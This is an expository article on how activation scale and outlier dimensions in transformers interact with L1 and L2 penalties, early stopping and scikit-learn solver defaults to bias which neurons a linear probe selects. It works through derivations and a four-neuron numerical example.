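# How feature scaling and sparsity penalties decide which neurons a probe selects

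## Probes, neurons and dimensions with very large variance

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of a text, called a concept, from the internal activations the text produces in a neural network. A concept might be that the text is in French or that it is computer code. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and keep the network frozen. If the probe is accurate on held-out examples, the concept can be decoded from a weighted sum of the activations.

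A probe's weights can also be used to rank neurons. For an activation vector h with coordinates h₁, h₂, …, the probe computes a score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b and predicts the concept when the score is positive. Each coordinate has its own weight, so one can sort the coordinates by absolute weight and treat the top ones as the neurons that carry the concept. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists three scores that researchers have used for such rankings: the absolute weights of a probe with an L1 penalty (which grows with the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero), the absolute difference between a neuron's means in the two classes, and the mutual information between the neuron and the labels. The paper's own probes had at most k non-zero weights, so a probe with k = 1 uses a single neuron.

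However, a neuron's weight depends on the scale of its activations. If we multiply the activations by ten and divide the weight by ten, the probe's score stays the same on every input, but the neuron ranks lower by absolute weight. The neuron's contribution, its absolute weight times the standard deviation of its activations, does not change, and it measures how much the neuron moves the score. The difference between weight and contribution would matter little if all neurons in a layer had about the same scale, but in trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, a few neurons have a much larger scale than the rest.

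Some authors, including Gurnee and colleagues, use "neuron" for one entry of the inner vector of a transformer's MLP layer, and others use it for one coordinate of the residual stream. The residual stream is a running vector that the transformer keeps for each token of text, and every layer adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers process each token separately. They multiply its residual vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each entry to get the inner vector, and multiply that by a second matrix to write back to the stream. Below, "neuron" means either one, with the type specified where it matters.

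Individual MLP units have a special status because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but in theory residual stream coordinates do not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) points out that every layer reads from and writes to the stream through full matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. A feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should then spread over all d coordinates, with about 1/√d of its size in each, or about 3% for a stream of 1,280 coordinates. We would therefore not expect large values to be concentrated in a few fixed coordinates.

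### How many there are, and how large

The first reports of outlier dimensions date from 2021 and concern models that are small by today's standards. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two, numbers 308 and 381, among the 768 residual coordinates of BERT-base, a text encoder from Google. They identified them indirectly, from the scaling factor and bias that the normalization layer applies to each coordinate. Both values had to lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. They saw the same pattern in RoBERTa, ELECTRA, XLNet and BART and something similar in GPT-2, and disabling the coordinates badly damaged the models. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed that one to five "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between word vectors in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet.

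Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average over all dimensions. After fine-tuning on classification tasks, the largest outlier in GPT-2 had a variance of about 3,512 (a standard deviation of 59), compared with 4.87 in BERT, 9.30 in ALBERT and 4.68 in DistilBERT. Across all tasks and random seeds, they found 8 distinct outlier dimensions in GPT-2, 4 in the small model Pythia-70M, and between 24 and 64 in each of the four encoders. Some of the gap in counts may come from the criterion, because the average includes the outliers. In a vector of 768 coordinates, a single one with variance 3,512 raises the threshold by about 23, enough to exclude neurons that would have qualified easily in BERT.

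Newer and larger models have them too. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They ranked all absolute activations in the layer over 50,000 text fragments and picked the dimensions whose median value fell in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 (opt-13b) and 38 (qwen-14b) such dimensions out of 3,584 to 5,120, and their values were on average 9 to 29 standard deviations above the layer's mean magnitude. Most were not outliers in earlier layers, so a list made at one layer cannot be assumed to hold at another.

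*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent survey of large open-weight models. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 of the residual stream is large on most tokens, whatever the input. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 also have persistent large coordinates. Better architecture has shrunk these coordinates in some models without removing them. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, and its largest residual activation is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is still larger than all others across tokens.

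MLP units can also reach extreme values. Most current models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, in which each unit applies a smooth nonlinearity to one linear projection of the input and multiplies the result by another. When a unit's two weight vectors point in similar directions, its output can grow with the square of the input. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this alignment in a Qwen3 model and in a model with a form of attention that needs less compute, and found that it rose steadily during training. The spikes drifted from channel to channel between about step 400 and step 5,400, then settled into a small fixed set of "hot channels". A finished model therefore has the same few extreme neurons for every input, and a ranking method that favours large activations could plausibly return the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

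### Where they come from

In 2023, Rudman and colleagues wrote that the field agreed these dimensions arise because common tokens far outnumber rare ones in the training data, which distorts the representations. Experiments with the training process have since shifted attention to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280. They measured the kurtosis of each token's activation vector, which equals 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. They replaced the normalization layer with a version that treats all coordinates alike, and the outliers remained. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against any reliance on the exact coordinates in floating-point arithmetic. They then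 trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis in its residual stream was almost exactly 3. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimizer, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. This makes the coordinate axes special, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes steps proportional to the gradient and behaves the same under any rotation.

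In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on the same children's stories with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a matching pattern for GPT-2 models: a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp, and about 3 with SGD. The SGD model in that paper was also the worst language model of the set, so outliers could simply come with better training. Caples and Neuhaus partly addressed this possibility by running SGD about sixteen times as long, until it reached the same loss as Adam. Their two models had identical data, so skewed token frequencies alone are not enough to cause outliers, at least at that very small scale.

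Adam does not seem to be sufficient either. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues varied both the optimizer and the architecture. When they kept ordinary normalization layers but switched to SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system, their measure of outliers fell from 61.4 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model, and the model predicted text slightly better. The measure also fell when they kept Adam but removed the normalization layers and made other changes to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, it peaked below 10 instead of above 600, at the same loss, though in a short run of 6 billion tokens. They conclude that the extreme cases come from an interaction between normalization and an optimizer that adapts each parameter separately.

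Qiu and colleagues argue that models learn to use very large coordinates to control the scale of the others. Before a layer reads the residual stream, normalization divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the whole vector, so one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. Training diverged when Qiu and colleagues capped activations at 100. When they gave the model an explicit gate after each normalization layer, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, with Adam still in use. *S2D* (2026), a paper on preparing models for low-precision arithmetic, instead treats the extreme magnitudes as mostly an artifact of optimization.

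The two positions can both be true. The capping experiment shows that a model of the standard design depends on large coordinates while it trains, and the optimizer experiments show that a different training procedure yields an equally good model without them. Neither position gives a reason to expect a high-variance neuron to represent the concept a researcher is probing for, such as French or computer code. It might still do so, but that needs separate evidence.

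### Large means, large variances and rare extremes

Much of the work above measures magnitude, and a neuron can have a large magnitude in ways that affect a probe quite differently.

A coordinate with very large values may have a large mean and hardly vary. In the final layer of XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found a coordinate with a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A coordinate equal to 180 on every token would dominate cosine similarity but carry no information, and the probe's constant term b would absorb it. To test this possibility, they removed the coordinate and found that similarities in the remaining space explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. Cosine similarity is an imperfect test because a constant coordinate also changes how it responds to the others, but they reached similar conclusions with Euclidean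 distance, which a constant coordinate cannot affect.

A neuron's activation may vary widely over all tokens. Such neurons are high-variance in the strict sense, and they matter most for probes. The five-fold criterion of Rudman and colleagues identifies neurons of this kind.

A high-variance neuron may also have ordinary values on nearly all tokens and enormous values on a few. These enormous values are called massive activations, and they tend to fall on the first token of a text or on punctuation. In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 on the first token. If a neuron has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on most tokens but jumps to 1,000 on one token in every thousand, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 32. If those jumps are all on first tokens, excluding first tokens from the probe's data brings the standard deviation back to 1. Whether this neuron counts as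 high-variance therefore depends on whether the dataset includes first tokens, a choice the researcher may have made without thinking about it. Coordinate 1423 is extreme on the first token but also large on most others.

Magnitude criteria, such as the median used by Macocco et al., do not distinguish a large mean from a large variance, and neither does the kurtosis of a single token's vector. There is less evidence on variance itself than the size of the literature suggests, but it agrees with the evidence on magnitude. He et al. found that subtracting each neuron's mean first made no qualitative difference to their outlier measure.

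A coordinate's relative size also depends on where in the network the activations are read. In one model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the normalization weight for the persistently large coordinate went as low as 0.004, while most other weights stayed close to 1. A probe on the output of that normalization layer would receive the coordinate at 1/250 of its relative size in the raw stream.

### Scale, mean gap and effect size

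To judge whether a neuron carries a concept, we need to compare the difference the concept makes to its activation with the neuron's scale. Let the mean gap Δ be the neuron's mean activation on inputs with the concept minus its mean on inputs without it. Let σ be its standard deviation within each class, which we assume is the same for both, and let s be its standard deviation over all the data. If the two classes are equally common, s² = σ² + Δ²/4. The effect size is d = Δ/σ. Rescaling the neuron multiplies Δ, σ and s by the same factor, so it does not change d.

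For normally distributed activations, d also determines how accurately the neuron alone can classify inputs. The best threshold is halfway between the two class means, |d|/2 standard deviations from each. The share of inputs on the correct side is therefore Φ(|d|/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share is 50% when d is 0 and 84% when d is 2.

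The example used from here on has four invented neurons and two equally common classes. Within each class, the neurons are normally distributed and independent of one another.

| Neuron | σ (within class) | Δ (mean gap) | d (effect size) | s (all data) | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 20.2 | 56% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 84% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.12 | 69% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 52% |

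A is the high-variance neuron. It accounts for more than 99% of the four neurons' total variance, and its mean gap is six times that of B or C, but that gap is small relative to its spread. D is nearly silent and barely helps the probe. Squared effect sizes add up for independent neurons, so the best linear probe on all four has an effect size of √5.1, or about 2.26, and an accuracy of 87.1%. A probe on B and C alone reaches 86.8%.

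B is the best single neuron for predicting the concept, and A adds almost nothing. But sorting by mean gap puts A first. A trained probe ranks the neurons in an order that depends on the penalty on its weights and on the units of the activations. These methods can therefore select different neurons from the four as the concept's neuron.

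## How a neuron's scale affects a probe with an L2 penalty

Multiplying a neuron's activations by a constant c and dividing its weight by c leaves every score unchanged. Training a linear probe with no penalty on its weights makes this adjustment automatically, because the training loss depends only on the scores, and rescaling a neuron does not change which scores the probe can compute. The best new weight is the old one divided by c, so the predictions and the neuron's contribution stay the same.

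This argument assumes that exactly one set of weights minimizes the loss. That assumption fails when there are fewer training examples than neurons, which is common in probing.

### Shrinkage depends on variance

An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. If we multiply a neuron's activations by ten, it needs a tenth of the weight for the same effect on the score, so its contribution to the penalty falls to a hundredth of what it was.

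The exact solution is easiest to derive for squared loss and a single neuron. Let y be 1 for inputs with the concept and 0 for the others. The probe minimizes the average of (y − b − wh)² plus λw². The intercept b carries no penalty, so it absorbs the means of y and h. This leaves

var(y) − 2w·cov(h, y) + w²v + λw²,

where v = s² is the neuron's total variance. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

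w = cov(h, y) / (v + λ).

With no penalty, the weight would be cov(h, y)/v. The penalty multiplies this weight by the shrinkage factor v/(v + λ), which is close to 1 when the variance v is much larger than λ and close to 0 when v is much smaller. At λ = 10, the GPT-2 outlier with a variance of about 3,512 would keep 99.7% of its unpenalized weight, while a neuron with a variance of 1 would keep 9%.

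Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, derives a more general form of the same formula for the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. The penalty shrinks the probe's fit along every component, and shrinks it most along those with the least variance. A component generally mixes many neurons, but in the four-neuron example, neuron A has so much more variance than the others that the first component lies within a third of a degree of A's axis. Hastie's result therefore nearly applies to the individual neurons in that example.

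In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) study features that are either 0 or 1. Such a feature has variance q(1 − q), where q is the share of ones, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients of rare features more than those of common ones, even if the true coefficients are the same. The weight on an MLP neuron that is usually silent shrinks similarly. If the neuron is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, its variance is 0.0099, and at λ = 0.1 it keeps 9% of its weight, compared with 71% for a neuron that is 1 on half of inputs.

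Hastie also explains that ridge regression (least squares with an L2 penalty) gives approximately the same weights as ordinary least squares on many copies of the data with random noise added to every input. In the units used here, the noise has variance λ. At λ = 10, its standard deviation is about 3.2, so it hides most of the variation in a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.7 but very little in one with a standard deviation of 20.

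### The example, one neuron at a time

When the two classes are equally common, cov(h, y) is Δ/4, where Δ is the mean gap. The table shows each neuron's contribution when the probe uses that neuron alone.

| Neuron | v (total variance) | Contribution at λ = 0 | at λ = 1 | at λ = 10 | Weight kept at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 409 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 97.6% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.118 | 0.017 | 4.8% |
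| C | 1.25 | 0.224 | 0.124 | 0.025 | 11.1% |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.025 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.001% |

At λ = 0, the order is B, C, A, D, which matches the order of the effect sizes. At λ = 10, it is A, C, B, D. The data are the same, but the three useful neurons are now in reverse order because the contributions of B and C have fallen sharply while A's has barely changed. A overtakes B at λ ≈ 1.9 and C at λ ≈ 2.5.

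The same mechanism can also reorder two ordinary neurons whose scales differ by less than a factor of two. B has twice the effect size of C, but C has the larger variance and passes B at λ ≈ 0.8.

To check that scale alone is responsible, we can divide A's activations by 20. A then has a variance of about 1 but carries the same information about the concept. Its contribution at λ = 0 is still 0.074, but at λ = 10 the rescaling reduces it from 0.072 to 0.007, below the contributions of C and B.

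### From Fisher's discriminant to the mean gap

A real probe fits all its neurons together. For squared loss, its weights still have a simple form. Let Δ now stand for the vector of mean gaps and W for the covariance matrix within each class, which we again assume is the same for both. The covariance matrix over all the data is W + ΔΔᵀ/4, so the weight vector w solves

(W + ΔΔᵀ/4 + λI) w = Δ/4.

The term ΔΔᵀw is a multiple of Δ, because Δᵀw is just a number. Moving it to the right-hand side gives

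(W + λI) w = Δ(1 − Δᵀw)/4,

and therefore w is proportional to (W + λI)⁻¹Δ. When the neurons are independent within each class, each weight is proportional to Δ/(σ² + λ).

As λ nears zero, the weights approach the direction W⁻¹Δ. This is Fisher's discriminant, the direction that maximizes the gap between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. For independent neurons, the weights are proportional to Δ/σ², and the contributions follow the effect sizes closely. In the example's joint fit, the contributions are 0.311 for B, 0.123 for C, 0.033 for A and 0.011 for D.

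When λ is far above every variance, W is negligible next to λI, and w approaches Δ/(4λ). The weights become tiny, but a classifier's predictions depend on their direction, which is now the difference-of-means direction. In the example, the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 6 : 1 : 1. Because A also has the largest standard deviation, it accounts for 98.5% of the sum of the four contributions.

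At intermediate values of λ, some neurons can be near the weak-penalty limit while others are near the strong-penalty limit. At λ = 10, the penalty is large compared with the variances of B and C, so their weights are nearly proportional to their mean gaps. The penalty is small compared with A's variance of 409, so A keeps nearly the weight it would have without a penalty. The joint contributions are 0.069 for A, 0.024 for C and 0.016 for B, the same order as when each neuron is used alone.

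The joint probe's accuracy falls as λ increases, from 87.1% without a penalty to 86.9% at λ = 0.1, 83.7% at λ = 1 and 67.2% at λ = 10. At λ = 10 the probe does worse than B alone, which reaches 84%. A researcher who had plenty of data and chose λ by held-out accuracy would therefore choose a small value, and A would not rank first.

With little data, a larger λ can be the better choice. Hastie points out that shrinkage helps most when there are many variables for each observation or when the signal is weak. A probe on several thousand residual coordinates with a few hundred labelled texts meets the first condition and may meet both. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an extreme case, an earlier finding that an infinitely strong L2 penalty classified two balanced Gaussian clouds best at every ratio of examples to dimensions. This makes sense if the clouds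 have the same spread in every direction, because Fisher's discriminant then points along the mean gap, and a strong penalty avoids the noise of estimating W. When one neuron has hundreds of times the variance of the others, Fisher's discriminant and the mean gap point in different directions, and the finding gives no reason to expect the strongest penalty to be best.

### What carries over to logistic loss

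The formulas above are exact only for squared loss. Most probes instead use logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and penalizes confident errors heavily. Squared loss can also work well for classification. In *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, Mai and Liao (2019) analysed classifiers on a mixture of two Gaussian classes in many dimensions and found that squared loss was the best choice with or without an L2 penalty, whatever the number of training examples.

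The rescaling argument applies unchanged to logistic loss, since it requires only that the loss depend on the scores. The result for large λ also holds. A very strong penalty keeps all the weights near zero, so the probe predicts almost the same probability for every input. The slope of the average logistic loss with respect to each weight is then −cov(h, y). This is proportional to the neuron's mean gap, so the resulting weight is too.

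The result at the other end also holds for logistic regression, but under stronger assumptions. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, the true log-odds of the concept are linear in the activations, with weights W⁻¹Δ. Logistic regression with unlimited data finds exactly these weights, so it agrees with Fisher's discriminant, though the two can differ on other distributions. With few examples, an unpenalized solution may not exist. Hastie notes that when a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, some logistic coefficients are infinite, and that a small L2 penalty fixes this. Perfect separation is almost guaranteed when a probe has more neurons than examples.

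Between the two extremes, the shrinkage factor holds only approximately. Each example contributes to the loss's curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This weight is 1/4 when p is 1/2 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For a neuron of variance v, the curvature of the average loss with respect to the neuron's weight is therefore at most about v/4, and it decreases as the predicted probabilities move toward 0 or 1.

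The *LogisticRegression* class in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies an L2 penalty by default. Its parameter C is the inverse of the penalty strength and equals 1 unless the user changes it. The program minimizes C times the loss summed over the n examples, plus half the sum of squared weights. For an undecided probe, the shrinkage factor is then about v/(v + 4/(Cn)), so 4/(Cn) corresponds to λ in the example.

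With 1,000 examples and the default C = 1, the equivalent λ is 0.004. This is far too weak to reverse the order in the example, where A moves into first place only when λ is above about 2.5 (C below about 0.0016). The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the neurons' variances. If all the activations were a hundred times smaller, their variances would be ten thousand times smaller, and the same default would have the same effect as λ = 40 does in the example. A researcher who uses one value of C for all layers may therefore get a nearly unpenalized probe at a layer with large activations and a heavily penalized one at a layer with small activations.

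### Correlated neurons

Hastie shows that ridge regression, which uses an L2 penalty, gives two identical inputs equal coefficients and pulls the coefficients of correlated inputs towards each other. When several neurons carry overlapping information about a concept, an L2 probe therefore gives weight to all of them, whereas an L1 probe tends to pick one and drop the rest. This might suggest that an L2 penalty also prevents a single outlier from dominating the probe.

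An L2 penalty makes correlated neurons contribute equally to a probe's output only when the neurons have similar scales. Suppose one neuron's activation is always c times another's. The prediction loss depends only on w₁ + c·w₂, so the penalty alone determines how the two neurons share that sum. For a given value of the sum, w₁² + w₂² is smallest when the weights are in the ratio 1 : c. The second neuron's standard deviation is also c times larger, so the contributions are in the ratio 1 : c². With c = 1 the two neurons contribute equally, but with c = 10 the larger one contributes 99%, even though both contain the same information. The 1 : c² ratio holds at every penalty strength above zero.

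An L2 penalty on raw activations thus spreads weight over correlated neurons without removing the advantage of high variance. Hastie's Bayesian reading of ridge regression explains why. The penalty corresponds to a prior belief that every weight comes from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Under this prior, before any labels are seen, A's expected effect on the score is about 29 times B's, because A's standard deviation is about 29 times larger.

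### Early stopping of gradient descent

A probe without an explicit penalty can show the same pattern if gradient descent stops before it reaches the minimum. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared ridge regression with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. For a single neuron with its weight starting at zero, the weight follows

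dw/dt = cov(h, y) − vw,

and after time t it has reached

w(t) = (cov(h, y)/v)(1 − e^(−vt)).

The factor 1 − e^(−vt) replaces the ridge factor v/(v + λ). Both factors are near 1 for a neuron with large variance and near 0 for one with small variance. Ali and colleagues matched the two methods by setting λ = 1/t and proved that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the largest ratio was 1.22, and the errors differed by less than half a percent when both methods used their best settings.

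Stopping at t = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 10. In the example, this gives contributions of 0.074 for A, 0.026 for C and 0.017 for B, almost the same as with the explicit penalty.

A high-variance neuron also makes early stopping more likely, because it limits the step size. The result that connects gradient descent to gradient flow requires a step size below 1 divided by the largest variance in any direction, or about 1/409 in the example. At that step size, A reaches 90% of its final weight in only a few steps, while C takes about 750 and B about 1,900. After 100 steps, the contributions are 0.074 for A, 0.059 for C and 0.041 for B, so A would still rank first even if nobody meant to regularize the probe. With enough training, the order becomes B, C, A.

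When there are fewer examples than neurons, even unlimited training does not remove the effect of scale. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training labels exactly, and Hastie observes that gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, converges to the one with the smallest sum of squares. Ridge regression converges to the same solution as λ goes to zero. For two copies of a neuron at different scales, this solution gives the same 1 : c² split.

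Ali and colleagues proved their results for least squares and left logistic regression to later work. The first training step is still easy to work out for logistic loss, because when all weights are zero the gradient is again proportional to the covariance. Gradient descent's first step moves each weight in proportion to its neuron's mean gap, which makes A's contribution about 172 times B's. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient. A's contribution is then about 29 times B's, so Adam reduces A's initial advantage but does not remove it.

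These calculations matter in practice because most earlier probing studies trained on raw activations, according to Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They found that the variances of individual dimensions differed substantially across layers of the models they studied. They worried that this could make comparisons between layers less reliable, so they standardized the activations before training, but they did not measure how much the raw scale would have changed their probes. According to scikit-learn's documentation, two of its gradient-based solvers, sag and saga, are guaranteed to converge quickly only when the features have roughly the same scale. Its solvers also stop after 100 iterations by default. The default solver, lbfgs, estimates the curvature of the loss from its previous steps,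 so it should be less sensitive to differences in scale than plain gradient descent.

### Solvers that penalize the intercept

All the derivations above leave the intercept b out of the penalty, which Hastie describes as the usual practice. However, liblinear, one of the solvers in scikit-learn, penalizes the intercept. It appends a feature with a constant value, 1 by default, to every input and uses that feature's weight as the intercept, so the weight is subject to the same L1 or L2 penalty as all the others.

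A neuron with a large and nearly constant activation can then serve as an intercept with a smaller penalty. For example, a probe for a concept that occurs in 1% of texts might need a constant of −4.6, the log-odds of a 1% event. Producing this constant through the artificial feature would require a squared weight of about 21. The coordinate that Timkey and van Schijndel found in XLNet has a mean of 180, so a weight of −0.026 on it produces the same constant with a squared weight of less than 0.001. If the coordinate hardly varied, minimizing the sum of squares would make it supply more than 99.99% of the constant, even if it contained no information about the concept.

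Such a neuron is a better substitute the less it varies, because any variation would add noise to the score. Its contribution, measured by standard deviation, would therefore be small. But its weight would not be zero, so a researcher who lists the neurons with non-zero or large weights could mistake it for part of the concept's representation.

Users can reduce the problem by raising the constant value of the artificial feature, which scikit-learn calls the intercept scaling. At a value of 1,000, the artificial feature can supply the constant with a smaller penalty than the XLNet coordinate, which would then supply only about 3% of it. Subtracting each neuron's mean beforehand prevents any neuron from supplying part of the constant.

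Scikit-learn's default solver for logistic regression since version 0.22, lbfgs, does not penalize the intercept. The earlier default, liblinear, does, so older probing code that never named a solver may have penalized the intercept unintentionally. Liblinear and saga are the only scikit-learn solvers for logistic regression that accept an L1 penalty.

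## Which neurons an L1 penalty selects

An L1 penalty adds λ times the sum of absolute weights to the loss. If a neuron's activations are multiplied by ten, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the score, so its penalty also falls to a tenth. This reduction is smaller than under an L2 penalty, but because an L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, a neuron's scale can determine whether it appears in the probe at all.

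### Soft-thresholding

For a single neuron under squared loss, the derivation starts as it did for the L2 penalty, again with an unpenalized intercept. If the probe minimizes half the average squared error plus λ|w|, the expression to minimize is

½(var(y) − 2w·cov(h, y) + w²v) + λ|w|,

where v is the neuron's total variance. The minimum is at

w = sign(cov(h, y)) · max(|cov(h, y)| − λ, 0) / v.

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. It subtracts λ from the size of the covariance and sets the weight to zero if the result is zero or negative. Some weights are exactly zero because the L1 penalty λ|w| grows at rate λ as soon as w moves away from zero, so a neuron that reduces the loss more slowly than that gets no weight. The L2 penalty λw² has zero slope at w = 0, so even a tiny covariance gives a neuron some weight.

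With an L2 penalty, the share of its weight that a neuron keeps depends on the neuron's variance. With an L1 penalty, the share is 1 − λ/|cov(h, y)|, which depends on the neuron's covariance with the labels. A high-variance neuron unrelated to the concept has zero covariance with the labels, so an L1 probe with unlimited data would never select it.

### The first neuron to enter

When there are many neurons, researchers often compute the whole path of solutions as λ falls. At a very large λ, all weights are zero. Neurons then enter the probe one after another, and under squared loss each weight changes linearly with λ between entries.

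The first neuron enters when λ drops below the rate at which some neuron can reduce the loss. For squared loss, this rate is |cov(h, y)|. Let p be the share of positive examples, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the neuron's means with and without the concept. The average of hy is pμ₁ and the average of h is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

cov(h, y) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)Δ.

Logistic loss gives the same rate, because its slope at zero weights is also −cov(h, y). With either loss, an L1 probe on raw activations therefore first selects the neuron with the largest p(1 − p)|Δ|. Since p is the same for all neurons, this is the neuron with the largest raw mean gap.

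Freijeiro-González, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2025), in *Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures*, give an equivalent rule for lasso (least squares with an L1 penalty) when the inputs are uncorrelated. Lasso selects an input when the strength of its relation to the target, measured after standardization, exceeds a threshold proportional to λ/σ, where σ is the input's standard deviation. Doubling σ therefore halves the threshold.

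The rule fails if the solver penalizes the intercept, as liblinear does. A large enough λ then sets the intercept to zero as well, so every prediction starts at ½ and a neuron's entry rate becomes ½|pμ₁ − (1 − p)μ₀|. With equal classes, this rate is still |Δ|/4. For a rare concept, the rate depends mostly on the neuron's mean, so a nearly constant neuron with a large value can enter first.

Sampling error gives high-variance neurons a further advantage. With n examples in two equal classes, the estimated mean gap has a standard error of 2σ/√n. Suppose a neuron with σ = 20 is unrelated to the concept. With 400 examples, its standard error is 2, so its estimated gap exceeds 1 in absolute value about 62% of the time. When that happens, it would enter before neuron B from the example, which has a true gap of 1 and identifies the concept with 84% accuracy. Reducing that probability to 5% would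 take about 6,100 examples.

### The example on raw and standardized activations

The table shows when each of the four neurons enters. The threshold is the value of λ at which a neuron would enter a probe that uses only that neuron, and the entry value is the λ at which it enters the joint probe under squared loss.

| Neuron | Threshold, raw | Entry, raw | Threshold, standardized | Entry, standardized |
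|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.074 | 0.038 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.224 | 0.164 |
| D | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

On raw activations, A is the only neuron in the probe from λ = 1.5 down to about 0.25. A one-neuron probe therefore uses A and is 56% accurate. B and C have equal mean gaps and enter together, although B's effect size is twice C's.

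Standardization divides each threshold by the neuron's standard deviation s. The neurons then enter in the order B, C, A, D, and a one-neuron probe reaches 84%. Each neuron after the first enters at a penalty below its own threshold, because the neurons already in the probe account for part of the difference between the classes.

A enters first on raw activations, but as λ falls, B's contribution passes A's at λ ≈ 0.20 and C's passes A's at λ ≈ 0.145. At λ = 0.1 the contributions are 0.184 for B, 0.073 for C and 0.045 for A, and the probe's accuracy is 86.7%, close to the best possible 87.1%. A researcher who chose λ for accuracy would get a good probe to which A contributes only a little.

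However, people who look for individual neurons usually want a short list, so they increase the penalty until few neurons remain, and scale matters most at that part of the path. In scikit-learn's version of the L1 penalty, λ corresponds to 1/(Cn). With 1,000 examples, the default C = 1 gives λ = 0.001 and a probe that uses neurons A, B and C. Lowering the parameter C to between about 0.0007 and 0.004 would leave only neuron A.

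Larsson and Wallin show that rescaling the inputs is equivalent to changing the penalty. An L1 probe on standardized activations makes the same predictions as a probe on centred raw activations whose penalty is λ times the sum of s|w|, where s is a neuron's standard deviation and w is its weight in the raw-activation probe. Since s|w| is the neuron's contribution, standardizing means the L1 term penalizes contributions instead of raw weights.

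### How much scaling changes selection on ordinary data

Larsson and Wallin compared two common ways of scaling inputs, standardization and division by the largest absolute value, on four public datasets. They fitted the lasso after each, chose λ by cross-validation, and converted the coefficients back to the original units. They listed the five largest coefficients under standardization next to the other method's values for the same inputs.

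| Dataset | Coefficients after standardization | After division by the largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| housing | −0.63, −1.4, 0.27, −0.99, 2.8 | −0.68, −0.78, 0, −0.34, 3.1 |
| a1a | 0.54, 0.33, −0.39, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.54, 0.52, −0.51, 0.32, 0.23 |
| triazines | 0.17, 0.069, 0.028, 0.071, 0.029 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| w1a | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.4, 1.7 | 0, 0.78, 0.63, 0.080, 0 |

Eight of the 20 coefficients became zero. On the triazines data, which describe chemical compounds, none of the five inputs remained, while on a1a all five did. Both methods sensibly try to put inputs on a common scale. The choice between raw and standardized activations could matter more in a transformer, where one neuron can have hundreds of times the variance of another.

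Prediction error may not reveal such differences. In a separate test on three datasets, Larsson and Wallin varied how strongly they rescaled the binary inputs. The lasso could reach a low error at every setting on two of them, but on the third, triazines, the error was sensitive to the rescaling.

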